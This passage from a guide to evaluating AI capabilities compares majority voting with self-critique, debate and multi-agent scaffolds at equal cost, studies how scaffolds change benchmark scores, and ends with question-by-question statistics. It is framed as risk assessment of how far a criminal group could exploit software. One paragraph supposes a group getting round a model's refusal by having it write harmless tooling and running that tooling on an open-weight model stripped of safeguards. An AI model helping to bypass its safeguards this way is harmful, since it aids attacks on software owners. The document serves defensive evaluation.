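When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win the vote. A model that is right 40% of the time will usually gain from voting if its mistakes are scattered over many answers. If it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes will lower its accuracy.

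Some evaluations instead count a question as solved if *any* of $k$ attempts is right. This has a very different probability, $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Chance of being right on one try | Majority of five is right | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |

The last column shows what someone could achieve with a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The criminal group in the government agency's evaluation can check answers against its own copy of the application. A person who asks a model for a medical diagnosis usually has no reliable way to check, so five conflicting answers may not help even if one of them is right.

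### Building the cost curve from one pool of samples

Voting works with any number of samples, so it produces a curve of accuracy against cost. A pipeline's design has earned its cost only if the pipeline scores above that curve. Running a separate experiment for every point would be expensive, but Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, built the whole curve from one pool:

1. Generate 16 independent chains of thought for each question, and record the answer and the number of tokens in each.
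2. Draw $N$ of the 16 at random, take the most common answer and add up the tokens. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
3. Do the same for several values of $N$ from 1 to 16, and join the points with straight lines.
4. Measure the average number of tokens the pipeline uses per question, and read off the accuracy of voting at that cost.

Drawing $N$ chains from a pool of independent chains is statistically the same as generating $N$ new ones, apart from a little random error from the draws.

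In one of Mirzaei's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 72.0% on GSM8K with a single chain of thought and 74.0% with a debate between three copies of the model. The debate used 2,539 tokens per question, compared with 292 for the single chain. Simple voting over repeated samples, using as many tokens as the debate, got 79.2%, which is 5.2 points higher than the debate.

The evaluator should count every token the pipeline generates, including critiques, abandoned attempts and hidden reasoning. Mirzaei left out input tokens, which favours the more elaborate methods because they reread their own output. Adding them for a method that rereads eight full solutions increased its largest loss to voting from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Independent samples can also run in parallel, whereas a critique can't start until the draft is finished.

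### Seven methods at equal cost

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued earlier for comparing methods at equal budgets in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. They gave each method up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that voting over chains of thought generally matched or beat more complex methods. The main exception among their five question-answering datasets was HotpotQA, where asking for a plan first and then voting did better than ordinary voting. They used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so many of the differences could have been noise.

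Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with a stricter design. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Every method answered the same questions, and he compared each with voting that used the same amount of compute. No method had access to the answer key.

Of the seven methods, ordinary chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan first, each use a single solution. Self-Refine runs three rounds of critique and revision. Reflexion asks the model to check its answer and, if the model judges it incorrect, to reflect on the mistake and try again. Mirzaei also made a forced version that always retries three times. In *best-of-N selection*, the model writes several solutions, here eight, and picks one. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of the model answer, read each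 other's solutions, revise, and vote on the final answer.

The table gives each method's difference from voting at equal cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed significant after correcting for testing several methods on the same questions.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
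| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | Not run | Not run |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | Not run | Not run |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | Not run | Not run |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best of 8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse. With a stricter correction across all 36, only the two largest losses remain significant. The pattern is more convincing than the individual results because Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8, which all require the model to inspect its own work, lost to voting in all 18 of their comparisons. The revision methods presumably lost partly because they turned some correct drafts into wrong answers.

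Ordinary Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, because the 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Reflexion's seemingly good result there is therefore the score of a single chain of thought. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions, so the same code ran a quite different procedure. Larger models can also accept wrong answers too readily. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge GSM8K answers, it rejected only 16% of the wrong ones. Evaluators should log how often a pipeline retries if the model's own judgment triggers the retries.

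The MATH-500 results are less certain than the GSM8K ones. Each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions before the final answer, and the scorer counted those as wrong. Voting is less affected because only some of the samples have to finish. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on questions where every method gave a readable answer. Best-of-8 on the 7B model went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 ahead, and Plan-and-Solve on the 3B model went from 4.9 to 8.5 ahead, both statistically significant. These questions were easier than average, so this analysis isn't clearly better than the original, but it weakens the claim that nothing beats voting.

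The results also cover only mathematics, where answers are easy to count. Critique may be more useful for essays, which can improve in many small ways and have no majority answer.

### Choosing an answer instead of counting votes

Best-of-N selection allows a particularly clean test because the evaluator can keep the samples fixed. Mirzaei took the eight solutions each model had already written and compared the solution the model chose with the most common answer.

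| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Votes decide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The differences are statistically significant at 1.5B and 3B but not at 7B. The smallest model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time, so it was hardly comparing the solutions.

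The larger model did better mainly because it agreed with the vote more often. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's choice differed from the majority answer on 30 questions, while the 7B model's differed on only 8. When the two differed and one was right, it was usually the majority answer. This suggests that a larger model's choices might become as accurate as the vote but not more accurate, although 8 disagreements are too few to show what a much larger model would do.

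*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how good a checker has to be before it should overrule a vote. In the paper's GSM8K tuning data, with four samples per question, an answer with three votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (about 9 to 1 against). To justify choosing the one-vote answer, the checker's approval would therefore have to be about 32 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one.

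When the solving models checked their own answers on GSM8K, they were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The ratio was 47.5 when gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, checked the answers instead.

On three mathematics benchmarks, with the same samples and instructions, self-checking lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points compared with voting, while the larger checker raised it by 3.5 to 5.9 points. The gain rose to between 5.6 and 12.7 points when the larger checker reasoned freely instead of filling in a structured form.

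This is good evidence that selection can beat voting, but not that it reveals more of the solver's ability. The solvers had 4 to 12 billion parameters and the checker had 117 billion, so the score reflects the abilities of both models. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't test the checker alone, or eight votes instead of four votes and a check. The fourth vote had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more would probably not have closed the gap.

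An evaluator who wants a model to judge its own samples can ask it to compare them in pairs. *V1* (2026) reports that this worked better than scoring each one separately at the same total budget.

### Does debate add anything to voting?

A debate begins with independent answers, so its first round is the same as voting. The later rounds must improve the results enough to justify the compute they use, which grows because each copy of the model reads what the others wrote. Wang and colleagues found that the answers became less varied with each round. If most of the copies start with the same mistake, the rest may adopt it.

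*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting on 23 small models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers on GSM8K and MMLU, and it scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

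In October 2026, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, offered an explanation based on limited space. Suppose each copy of the model has a window of $W$ tokens for both reading and writing. With $n$ copies, a question of $q$ tokens, messages of $m$ tokens and a small overhead $c$, the space left for reasoning is

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

In their set-up, a GSM8K question takes about 128 tokens, the overhead is 64 and each message takes 320. With five copies and a 2,000-token window, each copy reads four messages and has 528 tokens left for reasoning. A sixth copy reduces that to 208. According to the curve they fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, each copy's accuracy would fall from about 87% to 17%, because most solutions would no longer fit. Copies that only vote don't read messages, so each keeps 1,808 tokens however many votes there are.

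Nguyen and colleagues compared debate and voting across 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of the combinations. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference.

These results mostly agree with Mirzaei's, but here debate's disadvantage depends on the budget. Voting led by 42 points with a 1,200-token window, partly because many debating models had almost no space left to reason. At about 6,000 tokens, it led by less than one point. When the space for reasoning stayed fixed, reading another copy's answer helped some models and hurt others. It raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 and 4.1 points on two benchmarks and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.0 and 3.8. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Wunderlich and colleagues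 that found debate ahead when each copy had its own context.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two mathematical accounts of debate. In Choi and colleagues' account, each copy of the model starts with beliefs that match the average of its neighbours', and discussion doesn't make the right answer more likely on average. In Hu and colleagues' account, discussion can beat the initial vote under additional conditions. Which account applies depends on whether the copies have useful information to exchange.

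### Evidence from larger models

Some methods that fail on weak models work on stronger ones. Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones, on a game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. It did much worse than voting with GPT-3.5 but far better with GPT-4, even at equal cost, because voting stopped improving early. *L-MAD* (2026) found that in legal reasoning, agents that negotiated a shared answer generally did better than agents that voted if the models had at least 30 billion parameters, and worse if they had 8 billion. This is weaker evidence than an equal-cost test because negotiation normally uses more tokens.

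Equal-cost comparisons with voting are hard to find for frontier models. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a team with a coordinator raised average success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but using independent agents lowered average success on a planning task from 56.8% to 17.0%. These results don't show how the teams would compare with voting at equal cost, because the researchers matched the maximum number of steps instead of tokens, and the independent agents pooled their outputs without voting.

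*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) used equal budgets of reasoning tokens in its main comparison and found that a single agent did at least as well as a multi-agent system. The result also held across several Gemini versions without the token limit. This suggests that a single call at a higher effort setting is another useful control for reasoning models.

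*WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, provides the clearest result in favour of a complex pipeline. When GPT-5 worked as a team of agents that divided the problem into parts, continuing the same attempt was a better use of extra model calls than starting a second, independent one, up to about 1,200 calls. For a single agent working step by step, this was true only up to 22 calls. The agents in the team could build on each other's finished parts, which independent samples can't do.

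Newer models have since overtaken all of these. An evaluator testing a current frontier model should run the voting comparison instead of assuming the small-model results apply.

### When equal cost is the right standard

Wang and colleagues argue that a reasoning method should count as effective only if it beats a baseline with the same budget. Someone assessing risk could reply that an attacker doesn't care whether a success came from clever design or from extra computation. A criminal group that can afford a pipeline that exploits 61% of the applications has that capability whether or not voting or repeated attempts would have done just as well.

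That reply is correct, and the 61% is still a valid lower bound. Comparing at equal cost is the right standard for a different kind of claim, such as "self-critique improves this model's reasoning". Evaluators also need it when they compare two models, because a model that gets 16 votes per question has an unfair advantage over one that gets a single try.

The agency's limited budget still gives it a reason to run the comparison. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 63.3% with forced Reflexion and 73.5% with voting, using the same number of tokens. An evaluator who had tried only Reflexion would have reported a lower bound about ten points below what was easily achievable. The comparison should go up to the largest budget the attacker could have, since some methods, such as Tree of Thoughts, need a large budget to do well.

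The control also has to suit the task. Many different inputs can trigger the same security flaw, so the most common input among the samples is not necessarily more likely to be right. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows the same problem in causal reasoning, where a question can have several correct answers. For the trained models in that study, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while a program that checked each answer kept finding more correct ones up to 32 samples.

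For the agency, the equivalent of voting is a set of independent attempts, each tested on the group's own copy of the application. If a critique pipeline costs as much as three plain attempts, the agency should compare the pipeline's success rate with the share of applications exploited by at least one of three plain attempts. The pipeline and the plain attempts should get the same feedback from those tests. The software company should include voting in its evaluation only if it is willing to pay for several calls every time the product reviews an application.

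## Choosing a multi-step scaffold with planning, roles and tools

A scaffold runs the model in a loop with tools, so the model can look up facts it never learned and check whether its code runs, which repeated sampling can't offer. Changing the scaffold can move a score by tens of points. In the best-documented comparisons, a scaffold's tools and memory seem to matter more than how it divides the work into roles, though there are exceptions.

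### Three designs on one task

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a spreadsheet of a ferry's daily passenger numbers for 2019. The model has to work out how many passengers the ferry carried that year per resident of the island it serves, using the 2021 census and rounding to one decimal place. The ferry carried 86,924 passengers and the island had 1,240 residents, so the right answer is 70.1. In a single reply without tools, the model can't open the file or look up the census, so at best it can explain how to find the answer.

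The simplest scaffold is a reason-and-act loop, usually called *ReAct* after a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. The model alternates between thinking and using tools:

1. The software sends the model the question and a list of tools, such as a Python interpreter and a web search.
2. The model writes that it needs the yearly total and asks to run code that adds up the passenger column.
3. The software runs the code, which fails because the column contains the word "storm" on days when the ferry didn't sail. The software adds the error message to the conversation and calls the model again.
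4. The model reads the error, changes the code to skip those days and gets 86,924.
5. It searches for the census figure, finds 1,240, divides and submits 70.1.

Each step is a new call that includes the conversation so far, so the model can respond to information that wasn't available at the start, such as the storms. But nothing requires it to plan the whole task before it begins, and on a long task the conversation may exceed the context window.

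A *plan-then-execute* scaffold adds an initial call in which the model writes a plan without using tools: open the file, add up the passengers, find the 2021 census figure, divide, and round to one decimal place. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh conversation and carries it out with tools. Having the plan makes the model less likely to forget the rounding or the census year. However, the model writes the plan before seeing the spreadsheet, so it can't plan for the storms. If the plan contains a mistake, the model may follow it anyway.

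In a *planner, actor and rater* scaffold, the model plays three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps, the actor carries them out with tools and submits an answer, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. For example, if the actor uses the 2011 census by mistake and the rater notices, the planner adds a step to find the newer figure and the actor tries again.

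The rater has no answer key, so it can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, just as the critic in `self_critique()` can. Its objections are more useful, though, because the actor can check them with tools, whereas a model without tools can only reconsider its answer. For example, the actor may be able to find out which census a figure came from by searching again.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

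In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared these three designs using Inspect. GAIA tests general assistants on 466 questions that often require browsing the web, reading files and combining the findings. Starace used the 53 public questions at Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and the 86 at Level 2. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempted every question three times with each scaffold. GAIA's scoring program marked the answers.

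The table shows the percentage of correct attempts. Each gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffold. A software defect ended some Claude runs early. The scores and the first gap column exclude those runs, and the last column counts them as wrong.

| Level and model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan then execute | Gap | Gap with defective runs as wrong |
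|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25 | 23 |
| Level 1, Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13 | 7 |
| Level 1, Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 3 | 13 |
| Level 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Level 1, GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Level 2, Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Level 2, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
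| Level 2, Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| Level 2, GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2. An evaluator who ran only ReAct would have reported that Opus solves 56% of these questions, when it could solve 84%.

Before collecting any data, Starace published a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, this held for the three Claude models, whose gaps shrank from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. At Level 2, however, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. A regression on all the results confirmed that the effect of the scaffold differed between models, but most other models gained less from the planning scaffolds than Opus did. Starace therefore rejected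 the prediction. Stronger models don't consistently depend more on the scaffold either, since GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score at Level 2 and the smallest gap.

Starace also expected the planner, actor and rater to beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 they clearly beat it for the Claude models, by 19 to 28 points, but the gains of 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace's prediction that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents was wrong. However, only 16 questions had attached documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all ten of the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

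The planning scaffolds were more accurate than ReAct, although the models wrote less with them. At Level 2, the models averaged 4,800 output tokens with ReAct, 3,100 with the planner, actor and rater, and 2,900 with plan-then-execute. The models also recovered from errors more often with the planning scaffolds. In runs where a tool call failed, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with the planner, actor and rater, and 51% with plan-then-execute. Part of this difference reflects the planning scaffolds' higher overall accuracy.

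Choosing a poor scaffold can also waste money. Gemini with plan-then-execute had the highest Level 2 accuracy of any combination and cost about $0.23 per correct answer, estimated from token counts. Sonnet with the planner, actor and rater was less accurate and cost about $1.20.

### What else changed with the scaffold

The scaffolds also differed in their tools, so the 28-point gap can't be attributed to planning and roles alone. Starace ran ReAct as supplied in Inspect's library of evaluations, with a web browser that the model has to operate. The two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. If Opus was better at searching than at operating a browser, its score would have risen even without help from the planner and rater. The browser may also explain why ReAct needed 22 tool calls per Level 2 run, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds.

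Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other is a fairer test of structure, because they had the same tools. At Level 2, they differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and about 1 for Opus. At Level 1, the differences were 25, 1 and 3 points. On this comparison, the prediction that Starace rejected looks fairly accurate for the Claude models. Gemini is an exception, with an 11-point advantage for plan-then-execute at Level 2.

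Even Haiku's 26 points may have little to do with planning. The actor is told not to use markdown, labels or explanations, and the rater checks the format of the answer, while the executor is only told to give the bare value in the right format. A program marks the answers, so some of Haiku's failures with plan-then-execute could be correct answers that were badly formatted. An evaluator who sees a result like this should read some failed runs before concluding that planning hurts a model.

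Starace had intended to switch on the models' built-in reasoning, but left it unset because its cost varied unpredictably between providers. Without it, a separate planning call may supply thinking that the model would otherwise have done by itself, so the gains could be smaller in normal use.

It is also doubtful that reasoning was off for every model. Starace set no reasoning option, which Inspect treats as turning reasoning off, but Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier version of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model he tested, reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. If Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reasoned by default and the Claude models didn't, that could explain why only the Claude models clearly benefited from a planner and a rater. This is hard to check because the logs didn't keep the models' reasoning.

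Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All 348 unfinished runs were Claude runs, and the software defect caused 314 of them. Anthropic's web tool had started returning an error code that Anthropic's own programming library couldn't read. The defect affected only the two planning scaffolds, so counting the lost runs as wrong lowers their scores but not the ReAct score. For Opus at Level 2, excluding the lost runs raises the score of the planner, actor and rater scaffold from 70% to 84% and widens its lead over ReAct from 14 points to 28.

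The best estimate is probably in between. Counting the lost runs as wrong penalizes the scaffold for a bug in other software. Leaving them out assumes they would have gone as well as the rest, but the error appeared after Inspect had removed earlier web addresses from long conversations, which tend to come from hard questions. If Opus had got the lost runs right 56% of the time, as it did with ReAct, the gap would be about 23 points.

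### Scores move more than rankings

Comparisons on other benchmarks have also found large gaps. In Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified problems with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Both scores are very low by current standards, but the reasons for the difference still apply. The best public scaffolds usually gave the model more tools or computation. They also used knowledge about the benchmark, for example in separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 62.2% therefore partly reflects the work of the engineers who figured out how to break the problems down.

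Pimpale and colleagues used low- and high-elicitation scores to forecast how AI agents would improve. The low-elicitation forecast used one simple scaffold for every model, so the scores were comparable but conservative. The high-elicitation forecast also included the best public results. It came closer to what people could achieve, but almost every data point came from a different scaffold, so it mixed progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

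An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better may not need the best scaffold. According to Starace's summary, a 2026 study by Ndzomga covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of exact scores got worse, but the models' ranking stayed stable.

The GAIA results agree only in part. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku fifth at Level 2 with all three scaffolds. But GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, Gemini with plan-then-execute, and Opus with the planner, actor and rater (only if the defective runs are left out). A single scaffold is probably enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it can easily put closely matched models in the wrong order.

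Differences in tuning time can also distort a comparison. Starace reports that, for its time-horizon measurements, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. METR treats the figures as lower bounds, but the bounds are likely to be tighter for the two models that got more tuning.

METR has also used a scaffold called triframe, in which a single model proposes plans and votes on them. Starace's planner, actor and rater began as an approximation of triframe. METR later compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference for the two models it tested. That result is consistent with the small differences between Opus's two planning scaffolds. All the scaffolds in METR's comparison let a model run commands and respond to the results, and further changes in structure may add little once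 a model can do that.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

Memory can make a much bigger difference than roles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that this score came from a run with a "provider adapter". With the standard software, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

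As with GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, while the standard software relies on the notes the model selects to carry forward.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings, and the model used about a sixth of the output tokens. Under the old settings, Sol lost its earlier reasoning and had to work out the game again before every move from its past moves and some brief notes. This hurt its score badly because the benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, which penalizes a model for forgetting what an action does.

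ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with both setups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The usually quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap between the standard software and the adapter is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal with the standard software and hardly at all with the adapter, presumably because a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't need to work them out again. With the standard software, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the software kept.

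ARC Prize's results list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 (Sol) and 99.95% for GPT-6 (Astra), but Sol's score came from the official software and Astra's from the adapter. With the official software for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so most of the listed rise reflects a better model. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since the harness (another word for a scaffold) preserved Astra's own reasoning and didn't solve any games for it. But the article is right that people should know which setup produced a score.

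ARC Prize now publishes both a standard score, for comparing models, and an adapter score, which shows how well a model performs with its developer's own features. The adapter score is the relevant one for evaluating what a well-funded group could do with a model, because anyone using OpenAI's interface can switch on the same features.

In a third setup, Astra could also run code. It wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no code interpreter. Astra wrote the tools itself, though, which is quite different from being given them.

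### Whose ability does the score measure?

A scaffold can contain so much of the solution that the model inside it hardly matters. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, write scaffolds for weaker ones. Each strong model received instructions, sample code for calling the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers. It could write any scaffold, test it on those questions and revise it.

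The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks. Judging by the counts, the 195 practice questions appear to be among the 3,900, but they are too few to have changed the scores much.

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% without a scaffold and 91% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 built. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 62% without a scaffold. All 57 scaffolds that the builders wrote for GPT-5.4-mini improved its score.

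In many of these runs, however, GPT-5.4-mini answered few of the questions. In the run that scored 91%, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. One of Opus's scaffolds scored 88% with code answering nearly every question. That result is almost no evidence of GPT-5.4-mini's ability, because any other model in its place would have scored about the same.

The BigToM benchmark made this particularly easy. Its questions depend on whether a character saw something change, which is often explicit in the text. In a version of the sweater story that asked about Noah, a program could look for a sentence about whether he saw Hannah move the sweater, then pick the pantry or the bucket without understanding anything about beliefs. On average, code answered about 94% of the BigToM questions in the runs that recorded this.

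Qian and colleagues argue that scaffolding mainly recovers ability that a model has but doesn't use reliably. That can't be true of questions that a scaffold's code answered without the model. It is more plausible for one scaffold written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 87% with code answering 46% of the questions. Even if the code made no mistakes, GPT-5.4-mini must have answered roughly three-quarters of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about half of all the questions without a scaffold. Sonnet also contributed to this gain by writing the prompts and deciding which questions to leave to the model.

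As a control, GPT-5.4-mini also built scaffolds for itself. These averaged 71% in one coding environment and 66% in another, compared with 75% and 80% for scaffolds by other builders. So GPT-5.4-mini could achieve a good part of the gain without help from a stronger model, although it still needed the 195 answers. It seems fair to credit this part to GPT-5.4-mini, provided the report says that it wrote the code in advance with labelled examples.

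Scaffolds helped stronger models less and sometimes lowered their scores. Scaffolds from five builders raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 76% to an average of 87%, but nearly all of the improvement came from BigToM. In 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, Gemini did worse with the scaffold than without it. On one benchmark, its score fell from 98% without a scaffold to an average of 96% with one. A scaffold that helped last year's model may therefore lower a better model's score.

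Whether outside help should count depends on what the score is for. If a developer reports a score for GPT-5.4-mini, readers will expect GPT-5.4-mini to have done the work. But if a criminal group could get a stronger model to write the scaffold, the government agency should count the result as something the group could achieve, even though little of it is due to the weaker model.

A group with access to a stronger model might still use a weaker one, because the stronger model might refuse to attack an application but still write ordinary software for planning tasks and checking results. The group could then run that software with an open-weight model whose safeguards it had removed.

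### Rules for choosing and freezing a scaffold

1. Get the tools and memory right before adding roles. A good starting point is a ReAct loop with the tools the task needs. It should keep the model's reasoning between calls if the interface allows it, and summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The agency's scaffold also needs a command line and a copy of the application to attack.

2. Try at least one scaffold with a different structure on the development set, and give it the same tools, budget and answer format. Starace recommends running one alternative as a cheap way to find out whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. Check that every role receives the whole question, since a scaffold that splits up a multiple-choice question can lose the answer options.

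3. Tune the scaffold and the reasoning effort together. An evaluator who chose an effort level for GPT-6 Astra using the standard software would have paid for the maximum, which made almost no difference with the adapter.

4. Keep the simpler scaffold unless another one is clearly better. A one-point difference like that between Opus's two planning scaffolds doesn't justify the extra prompts, which all have to be maintained and can all go wrong.

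5. To compare models, run them all with one common scaffold, then run each with the best scaffold found for it after the same amount of tuning. Publish both scores and label them. The software company can skip this and test the scaffold in its product.

6. Record who or what built the scaffold, what examples the builder saw, and how many final answers came from code without a call to the model. If that last number is high, the score mostly describes the code.

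7. Before opening the test set, save the prompts, code, tool settings, context limits and exact software versions, and don't change them until the runs are over. Starace had to patch both Inspect and Anthropic's library, and an ordinary upgrade would have removed either patch. He also began to cut inputs at 200,000 tokens partway through, so some of the repeated runs used a slightly different scaffold from the original ones.

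8. Decide in advance which failures allow a rerun. Starace's software repeated runs that had crashed or never started, but never runs that had produced a wrong answer. If some runs can't be recovered, report the score both with those runs counted as wrong and with them left out. For Opus with the planner, actor and rater, the two scores were 14 points apart.

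## Separating a real gain from noise and artefacts

A new pipeline can score higher than the old one by luck, or because it changes how answers are formatted and scored. Comparing the two pipelines question by question, over several runs, shows how much of the gain could be luck. Repeated runs don't expose formatting and scoring artefacts, because a scorer that misreads answers will misread them in every run. The surest way to catch these errors is to read the replies.

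### Comparing question by question

Suppose an evaluator adds a critique step and runs the old and new pipelines once each on the same 200 questions. The old pipeline gets 120 right (60%) and the new one 132 (66%).

| | New pipeline right | New pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipeline right | 110 | 10 |
| Old pipeline wrong | 22 | 58 |

Both pipelines answered the same questions, so if the test happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall together and the difference between them hardly changes. An evaluator who treats the scores as two separate measurements ignores this and gets a 95% interval for the gain of −3.4 to 15.4 points, which is too wide to show whether the gain is real.

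Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends working with the difference on each question. Let $d_i$ be the new mark minus the old mark on question $i$. It is 1 for the 22 questions that the new pipeline fixed, −1 for the 10 it spoiled and 0 for the other 168. The average difference and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{22-10}{200} = 0.06, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}} \approx 0.028$$

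The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, or about 0.5 to 11.5 points.

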